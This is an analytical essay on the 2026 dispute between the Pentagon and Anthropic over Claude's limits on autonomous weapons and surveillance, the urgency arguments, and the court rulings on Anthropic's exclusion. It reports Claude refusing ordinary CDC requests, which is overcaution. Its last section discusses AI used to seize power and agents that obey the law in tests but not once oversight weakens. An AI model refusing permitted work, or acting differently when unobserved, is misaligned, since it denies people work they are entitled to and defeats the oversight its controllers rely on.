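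Pentagon officials were arguing, as the NSA had about FISA, that a restriction was too slow for the danger. Their case differs in that the restriction came from a contract rather than a law, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model. It still makes sense to ask how much time officials would have in a missile attack and how long the restriction would delay them.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

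American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always contained the two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

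That fall the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, a platform to give the department's three million staff access to AI models. Officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not consider Claude safe for either prohibited use. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

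Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then made the demand general policy. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

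The memorandum was mainly about how fast the department buys and installs software, which takes weeks or months, while the missile argument is about responding within seconds. Officials switched between these two kinds of urgency during the dispute, although a rule that slows a purchase may have no effect on a battle.

Relations worsened in January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defense software company that supplied Claude to the military, what part the model had played. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

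On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until late afternoon on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or it might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. A federal judge in California ruled the designation unlawful in August.

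Pentagon policy did not require an answer by that Friday, since Hegseth's memorandum had given officials until July 8 to change the contracts. Hegseth may have wanted to settle the matter before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. But Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and the model was still in service when the fighting began. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, the military used some of the classified systems that contained Claude in the Iran war.

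### Two accounts of the missile question

Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. Albergotti reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to let Claude help stop an attack with hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can maneuver. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

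The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a Washington Post account, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. In this version, the weapon is a nuclear missile and the meeting took place in January. A defense official characterized Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every draft it had proposed allowed Claude to support missile defense. Amodei said the same to Hegseth at the February meeting.

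In a court declaration in March, Michael dated the conversation to December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of their limits. His date fits Albergotti's report. The January date may be a mistake, or the subject may have come up twice.

Michael also described the talks on a podcast that month. The Republic reported that he said he had given Anthropic the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile and the company had answered, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." He said he then asked about a swarm of drones, and the company offered an exception for that too.

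These accounts can be reconciled. Amodei could have given a careless answer in December, or Michael could have misunderstood him, and the company could then have offered to put missile defense in the contract. Either way, Michael himself says Anthropic offered the exception before the talks broke down. By late February, Michael objected to having exceptions at all, and the two sides were no longer arguing about whether Claude could help shoot down a missile.

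### Why the Pentagon did not want exceptions

Michael's main argument was that nobody can list the military uses of AI in advance. "I can't predict for the next 20 years," he said on the podcast. A contract that permits missile defense and drone defense may not cover defense against a weapon that an enemy invents in 2030, and the Pentagon would then have to negotiate again.

This argument about time is better than the one about the telephone call. Suppose an enemy starts using a new kind of drone that kills soldiers every week. Engineers could adapt Claude to counter it in two weeks, but the contract doesn't clearly allow this, and changing it takes three months, which is how long Michael said the talks over his scenarios took. In this case, waiting for a contract change could take too long.

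The Pentagon would still have had other lawful options. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to lawful-use terms, according to Michael, though some still had to prepare their systems for classified work. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. A second supplier was therefore only a partial solution in February 2026, but it becomes a better one as more companies enter classified work. The parties could also have written a broad exception for defense against any weapon in flight, so that a new missile or drone would not need a new clause.

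Officials also said that soldiers cannot work with tools whose permitted uses are uncertain. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one told Albergotti. The official who spoke to Axios said there was considerable gray area around Anthropic's two limits, and that negotiating each case would be unworkable. A commander planning an operation needs to know what she may use. If several companies supply parts of one system and each forbids different uses, she has to comply with all of their limits.

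The last argument was about authority. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive for a bad decision about national defense. Many people who distrust this administration would still not want a supplier deciding which wars its products may be used in.

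The argument about authority does not depend on speed. If Anthropic had promised to answer the phone within one second, at any hour, Hegseth would presumably still have objected, because the company would still have been deciding. That objection is legitimate, and people can debate it openly, as they can debate whether probable cause is too strict a standard for wiretaps. The missile story makes the objection to the company's authority sound like an objection to delay.

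It is also debatable whether Anthropic's limits amounted to a veto. A company that declines to sell a product for one purpose doesn't stop the buyer from pursuing that purpose by other means. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told the Post that the Pentagon's solution was "to cancel the contract". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's main AI targeting project, called the limits reasonable. According to O'Brien, Shanahan thought models like Claude were "not ready for prime time" in national security work, least of all in fully autonomous weapons.

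### The time available to stop a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia or China. A missile fired from a submarine closer to shore could arrive in 15 minutes or less. U.S. interceptors in Alaska and California are designed to hit warheads in the middle of their flight, which leaves crews some minutes to decide. A hypersonic glide weapon flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radars detect it later.

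On the podcast, Michael imagined having 90 seconds to respond. He was talking about Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump wants to build partly in space. A ballistic missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes. To hit the missile in that time, an interceptor in orbit must start moving very soon after satellites detect the launch, so 90 seconds is plausible and may even overstate the time available.

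Ninety seconds is too short for a telephone call to a company. In May 2007 the Justice Department took an hour and 48 minutes to find the Attorney General and brief him on one request. If Anthropic had insisted on a call during an attack, the Pentagon would have been right to refuse.

Commanders decide before an attack what missile-defense crews may shoot at and under what conditions, so crews don't normally have to ask for permission during one. Engineers build some of those decisions into the weapons. The Navy's Phalanx gun, which has defended ships since 1980, can track an incoming missile and fire at it without a separate order for each shot.

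The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also deals with this problem beforehand. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current public text, exempts certain defenses against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from this review. To qualify, a weapon must have a human operator supervising it, fire at objects and not people, and protect a base, ship or vehicle with people in it. Michael's other example on the podcast, a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep, would seem to qualify if an operator is awake to supervise it. A shield for the whole country might not count as local defense, but then the officials would review it years before a missile attack.

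Similarly, lawyers and engineers read a contract's usage restrictions when they decide what to build. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's policy for the military as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it through the software, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The judge found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from the usage policies.

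No approval step ran during an operation, so the contract's restrictions would not have delayed a response to a missile attack. Anthropic said all its drafts allowed missile defense. Even if the contract had forbidden it, an interceptor using Claude would still have fired, and the parties could have argued about the breach afterward. The Pentagon still had good reason to want missile defense in writing, since it shouldn't sign a contract that it expects to break.

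A short window also does not by itself justify removing a check. A president deciding whether to answer a nuclear attack has at most the same half hour, yet a senior defense official told the Post that the Pentagon still requires a human "in the loop" for every decision to use nuclear weapons. The department accepts that delay because a mistaken launch would be catastrophic. Hitting an empty rocket stage in space by mistake would do much less harm, and this difference justifies automating missile defense at least as much as the shortage of time does.

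### Hesitation without a phone call

The Pentagon's defenders could reply that a restriction can slow people down even when they don't have to ask permission. An officer who isn't sure whether the contract allows something may wait for a lawyer. She may also worry that Claude will refuse an instruction at a bad moment. Michael said he needed a partner who was "not going to wig out in the middle".

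In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The refusals presumably happened because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The military uses a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. The model itself could still refuse because of its training.

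A contract term allowing "all lawful uses" would not fix this, because signing a contract does not retrain a model. Testing helps more. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitate the planned uses, and they could add prompts sent during a simulated attack. Tests can't cover every situation, so a commander would be unwise to rely on any single language model to stop a missile, whatever its maker's policies.

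The doubt about wording is a stronger point for the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can stop it. That definition covers both a supervised missile defense system and a drone that selects people to kill in a city. A weapon that attacks only a particular group of tanks an officer has selected is semi-autonomous.

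People in the dispute did not always use the words this way. On February 26, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". About a week later, Michael argued for an autonomous response to missiles that a human operator might not be able to tell apart by eye. The two positions can be consistent if supervising a machine counts as involvement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* noted that the directive's definitions had become part of the February dispute. An officer reading a contract that said only "fully autonomous weapons" could reasonably be unsure what it covered.

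The parties could have reduced the doubt without removing the limit by copying the directive's definitions, listing the permitted defensive uses, and letting a commander act first in an unclear case and tell the company later. This last provision would resemble an emergency authorization under FISA. Anthropic might not have agreed, and the Pentagon might not have accepted even this much supervision by a supplier.

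"All lawful uses" also leaves some doubt, because someone still has to decide what the law allows. But it leaves one less document to interpret, and the lawyers who interpret the rest work for the commander's own government. The Pentagon's term would probably have caused somewhat less hesitation than Anthropic's, though the difference would come mostly during planning, when there is time to ask what is allowed.

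### Targets on the ground

Missile defense is an unusually easy case for automation. The defender has very little time to respond, the enemy sets that limit, and the target is a machine flying toward the defender. Target selection on the ground usually lacks at least one of these features. A bridge or a headquarters will be in the same place tomorrow. A truck that appears to carry a missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, so it is closer to the missile case, but it may turn out to be an ordinary truck.

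The war with Iran shows how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Palantir's Maven system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven grew out of the project Shanahan led, which used AI to analyze drone footage.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, close to the 90-second window in Michael's example, which came from the speed of an imagined Chinese missile. But American commanders largely set the 86-second pace themselves by deciding how many places to hit in a day.

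The figure also doesn't show that anybody had only 86 seconds to check a target. If 100 officers had shared the work evenly, each would have had ten targets and almost two and a half hours per target. Planners had presumably also prepared many of the strikes before the war began.

The missile threat dictated some of the attack's pace. Once the war had started, Iranian crews could fire their missiles or move them, and a launcher that survived the first hour might kill people in the second. Attacking many sites at once also keeps an enemy from hiding what is left. But a commander who decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day instead of 500 halves the time his staff can spend on each one. If he then says there was no time for a second look, he caused that shortage himself. He may have had good military reasons for his decision, and he should have to give them.

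One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would have happened if a particular strike had waited an hour. A warhead in flight would have landed, but waiting to strike a building would often have changed nothing, unless the person or weapon inside was about to leave.

The question matters because a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The school was a fixed site, so if the intelligence was out of date, a check against recent pictures might have caught the mistake. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the pace of the campaign is why no one made such a check.

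At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, adding AI to one step of the process creates time pressure at the next. A system that proposes ten times as many targets leaves a human reviewer a tenth of the time for each, unless commanders add reviewers or let some proposals wait.

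### Surveillance of Americans

The missile argument does not support the Pentagon's demand on surveillance. Building a picture of millions of people from their location records, purchases and messages takes weeks or years, and no official seems to have described a case in which it had to start within minutes. If agents learn that a particular American is about to carry out an attack, FISA and criminal law already provide emergency procedures for intercepting his communications.

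Michael objected to the scope of Anthropic's surveillance limit, saying the company "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its model. His complaint may be fair, since the law allows the government to do a good deal with public information. Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If so, the limit would have restricted the Pentagon little, although officials might still have worried about where Anthropic would draw the line.

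The ultimatum required Anthropic to give up both limits. The missile example concerned only autonomous weapons, and it described a use of them that Anthropic had offered to allow.

### The Pentagon's own waiver for urgent need

The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also let the deputy secretary waive the senior officials' review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of four officials can request a waiver, including Michael, as undersecretary for research and engineering.

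The waiver removes only the two rounds of senior approval. The directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment over the use of force remain, and the official who requests a waiver does not decide whether to grant it. But the directive does not define an urgent need, set an end date for a waiver or require later review. All five officials work in the same department, so the process is close to self-certification.

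It isn't clear how often the Pentagon has used the waiver, if at all. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, so either no weapon had met the conditions for a review or officials had waived it. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Notification does not stop a waiver, but it makes it harder for officials to issue waivers routinely without outsiders noticing.

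Hegseth's January memorandum may have opened another way around the review. It told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive it, though the memorandum does not mention the directive. A board that meets monthly is not designed for emergencies, so if it waived weapon reviews, the reason would be the general race to adopt AI rather than a particular danger.

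In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, 2026, Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. In July a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

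The 90-day period ended on September 3. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text, with its waiver, is still the latest public version.

Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or prevent its use, without the government's approval. This is a sensible precaution, because a supplier with a remote switch could cause the delay that Michael feared, though Anthropic had no such switch. The memorandum lets agencies keep working with companies that repeatedly violate its policies if national security requires it, but only for up to a year at a time and with a written report to the White House within 30 days. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 has neither safeguard.

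The Pentagon itself causes some of the delay in defending soldiers against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy. In November 2026 Hegseth issued new guidance to speed them up. A base that lacks the laser in Michael's example may well be waiting for one of those approvals.

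## The urgency exception and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

After the contract talks over Claude failed, Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic from military work under two laws. One normally lets a company object before the government excludes it, but Hegseth skipped that step by citing an urgent national security interest. Anthropic sued over both exclusions. In August 2026 one court found that the Pentagon had shown no urgency, and four weeks later another court upheld the exclusion made without advance notice.

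### Two laws against risky suppliers

Both laws deal with "supply chain risk", roughly the danger that somebody will tamper with a product so that it spies on its users or fails. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, and applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert one. The Pentagon does not have to warn the company first, but the secretary must consult his procurement officials, decide in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

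The relevant part of the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is section 4713 of title 41. It is broader, since the risk can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, but it also protects the supplier better. Before deciding, the head of an agency has to notify the company, which then has 30 days to submit its objections.

The same section contains an exception for emergencies. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice if he determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. He must still notify the company and let it respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent interest.

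This resembles an emergency authorization under FISA, except that an excluded company sends its objections to the official who excluded it, not to a judge. The company also has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears all challenges under section 4713.

Hegseth invoked both laws on March 3. Anthropic later complained that he had claimed urgency "in a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), an article on an AI news site.

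### Judge Lin finds no urgency

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the designation under section 3252, President Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic. She blocked all three in March. On August 27, she ruled against the government on most of the case.

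Section 3252 does not require advance notice to a company, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process may. Lin weighed Anthropic's interest in its reputation and government work, the chance that a hearing would prevent a mistake, and the burden it would place on the government. She accepted that an emergency can justify acting first and holding the hearing afterward. If the government wants to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money, for example, a warning would give the group time to move it.

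A warning could hardly have had that effect here, because Anthropic already knew the designation was coming. Hegseth had threatened it three days before he announced it on social media.

Lin thought a hearing could have corrected a basic error in the Pentagon's risk assessment. In that four-page memorandum, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained in a letter that it had no access to installed models. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a later version of Claude.

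Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, so "concerns about future models are not exigent". Officials could have waited to install the next version until they had read Anthropic's reply. They also did not show that a need for secrecy had prevented them from giving notice, and they later filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

The contract talks continued after the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin found this behavior inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its software, and treated it as evidence that the national security reason was a pretext. Whether there had been time for a hearing was a separate question.

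The continued talks are less damning if the Pentagon mainly feared Anthropic's usage restrictions, because Michael could have removed that danger by negotiating a contract without them. But the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, a risk that a new contract would not have removed.

Lin also found that the wrong person had assessed the risk. Pentagon regulations give the job to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael did it. The government said that a reorganization had moved the task to his office, but he was also leading the negotiations at the time. He completed his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

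### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the court considered the case. Three judges refused on April 8. In their order, they treated the meaning of an urgent national security interest as a new and difficult question.

The same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not need to decide whether Hegseth had properly used the urgency exception, because it held that any mistake had been harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his decision. The court said that after this "failed challenge" Anthropic could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had hurt it.

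The D.C. Circuit majority did accept the urgency argument on due process, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after excluding it. The court wrote that the department had "promptly notified" the company and given it a fair opportunity to respond.

The court's reasoning about harmless error has the practical advantage of avoiding another hearing, after which Hegseth would very probably have reached the same decision. But he had already announced in February that the decision was final, so his refusal in June is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard from Anthropic before committing himself in public. If a later refusal always cures the missing notice, an agency has little reason to give notice on time.

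The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, considered Claude a risk partly because it had refused some government requests under restrictions that Anthropic had trained into it. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work as needed. The court said Anthropic could still change Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber".

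That is a good reason not to depend on Anthropic for years, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not wait a month for the company's objections.

The majority also mentioned delay when considering less drastic measures. It said Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" to avoid examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. That examination could well have taken months, but giving Anthropic notice required only a letter to one company.

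### What the dissent said

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposed the ruling, says her dissent dealt entirely with the definition of supply chain risk, so it did not rest on a finding that there had been no emergency.

Henderson noted that the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her view that Congress did not intend to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

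Her interpretation would have decided the case regardless of urgency, because Hegseth could not have used section 4713 against Anthropic if the company's restrictions were not a supply chain risk.

At the oral argument in May, Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026). That remark was not part of her written reasoning.

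### Why the courts disagreed

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no reasonable basis for putting Anthropic in that category. Section 4713 covers manipulation by anyone, and the D.C. Circuit's majority held that the person's motive does not matter. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

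Lin was also reviewing much broader orders than the D.C. Circuit was. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to defend as a precaution.

The different statutes do not explain the disagreement about due process, because the Constitution applies to both. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. On August 18, five weeks before its Anthropic ruling, that court had considered the Pentagon's designation of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". As Lin read the decision, the government must notify an organization and let it reply before calling it a security risk, unless it shows a specific need for urgency. She saw no reason to treat Anthropic differently.

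The courts seem to have differed mainly in how far they accepted the Pentagon's judgment without demanding proof. Lin agreed that officials deserve deference on national security, but she required evidence of an emergency and found none. The majority in Washington, as quoted by CCIA, called for "more deference" to the Pentagon's "assessments of national security".

There are good arguments for deference. Judges do not know how a military system would perform if Claude refused an instruction, and a mistaken ruling could cost lives. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be dangerous even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

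But judging how dangerous a restriction is takes more military knowledge than judging whether there was time to read a company's reply. Before either ruling, Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts have to separate genuine national security judgments from pretextual ones. A judge can defer to the Pentagon about the danger and still ask what harm a 30-day wait would have caused.

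### Whether the Pentagon could have waited

The dates make that question easier to answer. The last column counts days from Hegseth's public announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announced the designation | 0 |
| March 2 | Michael completed the risk assessment | 3 |
| March 3 | Hegseth signed the formal determination | 4 |
| March 4 | Anthropic received notice, and Michael wrote that a deal was close | 5 |
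| March 5 or 6 | The Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days | 6 or 7 |
| March 19 | The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials | 20 |
| June 3 | Hegseth refused to reconsider | 96 |
| September 1 or 2 | The 180 days ended | 186 or 187 |

If the Pentagon had given formal notice on February 24, when Hegseth first threatened the designation, Anthropic's 30 days to reply would have ended on March 26. If the Pentagon had given notice on March 4, they would have ended on April 3, five months before the deadline for removing Claude.

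The Pentagon could answer that an urgent decision can still allow an orderly withdrawal. A hospital that finds a fault in its ventilators may order new ones the same afternoon but keep using the old ones for months, because switching them off would kill patients. Similarly, removing Claude overnight during the war with Iran might have been more dangerous than keeping it. Under the removal order, staff were to act "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most.

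This is a good explanation for the slow withdrawal, but not for why Anthropic had to wait for its hearing, unless the hearing would have delayed the withdrawal. Officials could have started looking for a replacement while the company prepared its reply, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

A hearing might have caused one real delay, in stopping contractors from using Claude in work for the Pentagon. In another 30 days, they might have built it into more systems. The government argued to Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers were not enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She answered that existing rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors, and that nothing in the record explained why those rules were inadequate. The Pentagon could also have asked its contractors to pause new projects with Claude for a month.

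The usage restrictions were not new. By Michael's account, the conversation about calling Anthropic during an attack took place in early December, and the Venezuela operation followed a month later. If those events created the danger, officials had about two months or more to give 30 days' notice, and their own delay caused much of the urgency.

The known facts support a need to start replacing Claude quickly much better than they support a need to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. The Pentagon's best argument is that the situation changed at the end of February. Amodei's final refusal came two days before the war began, and officials may have concluded only then that they could not settle the dispute, while troops were relying on Claude. That would be a good reason to start replacing it immediately. But Hegseth had chosen the February 27 deadline himself, and the Pentagon kept using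 Claude while it looked for alternatives.

### The request for a full-court rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the majority was wrong to call this harmless. It also argues that an American company has received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", because earlier decisions required notice for such groups unless the government showed a specific need to skip it.

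A majority of the court's active judges would have to agree to a rehearing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that they probably will, since the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample. The full court might also focus on what counts as a supply chain risk, which divided the three judges, and again leave the meaning of "urgent" undecided.

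*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing in November. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request, so the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force.

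## How AI systems respond to claims of urgency

When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, it counted Claude's refusals of some government requests as part of the risk. Refusals can be a nuisance, but bypassing a legal check has usually required people to carry it out, and some of them have refused or asked awkward questions. An AI model that obeys whoever controls it would remove that obstacle.

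### Bypasses that need many people

Most people asked to take part in a bypass cooperate. Hundreds of people had clearance for the post-2001 program, and it kept running. The phone company employee who refused one of the FBI's exigent letters gave way when his supervisor overruled him. The refusals that changed something, such as Comey's and Goldsmith's in 2004, came from a few people who knew the law and had some power.

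A small chance of refusal adds up when a plan needs many people. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 20 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and all respond to the order in the same way, the chance stays at 5 percent. Real people are less independent than this, because they copy each other and assume that someone else has checked, so the chance that at least one of them refuses or reports is lower than 64 percent.

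Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) applies this reasoning to the most extreme case, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize power. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. The paper is about future AI systems that could replace many of those people because they surpass the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely to attempt a coup, and includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

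Skipping a warrant is much less serious than staging a coup, and an official who does it may have good intentions. But like a coup leader, she needs someone to carry out her orders, in this case by switching on the wiretap, and it matters whether that someone can refuse.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

One proposed remedy is to build AI agents that obey the law even when the person giving the orders does not. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. Since people use computers to commit crimes, such agents will be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will refuse illegal instructions before giving the agents any official power.

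A law-following agent asked by a supervisor to start a wiretap would ask whether a court order or an emergency authorization existed. If neither did, it would not start listening, however worried the supervisor sounded.

One objection is that an agent that doubts its commanders could fail them in a real emergency. Copies of one model may all refuse at once for the same mistaken reason, whereas a disobedient officer can be replaced within minutes. The commander may also be unable to give the agent evidence of the emergency because it is secret or would take too long to collect. Emil Michael had a similar worry about Claude.

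The law already makes exceptions for emergencies, which partly answers this objection. An agent that follows the law would have to follow these exceptions too, so one that refused every search without a warrant would be badly designed. Lawyers and engineers can also settle most questions about a foreseeable emergency in advance, as with missile defense. A new kind of emergency that nobody has tested for is harder, and a commander facing one would want people or simpler software to fall back on.

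A harder problem is that officials and judges disagree about what the law is. In October 2001, a law-following agent at the NSA would have seen an order signed by the president and certified by the Attorney General. To refuse, it would have had to conclude from its own reading of FISA that both were wrong, and most people would be uneasy about a machine that confident in its legal opinions. If it had accepted the certification, it would probably have helped to start the program. An agent that deferred in this way might still have stopped many of the FBI's exigent letters. So a law-following agent is likely to be most useful against cruder bypasses, where the paperwork is missing or false.

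The training also might not hold. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warned that an agent might appear to obey the law during tests and stop once oversight weakened. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who advocate law-following AI, described it fairly cautiously in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

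### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. Both companies anticipated appeals to urgency.

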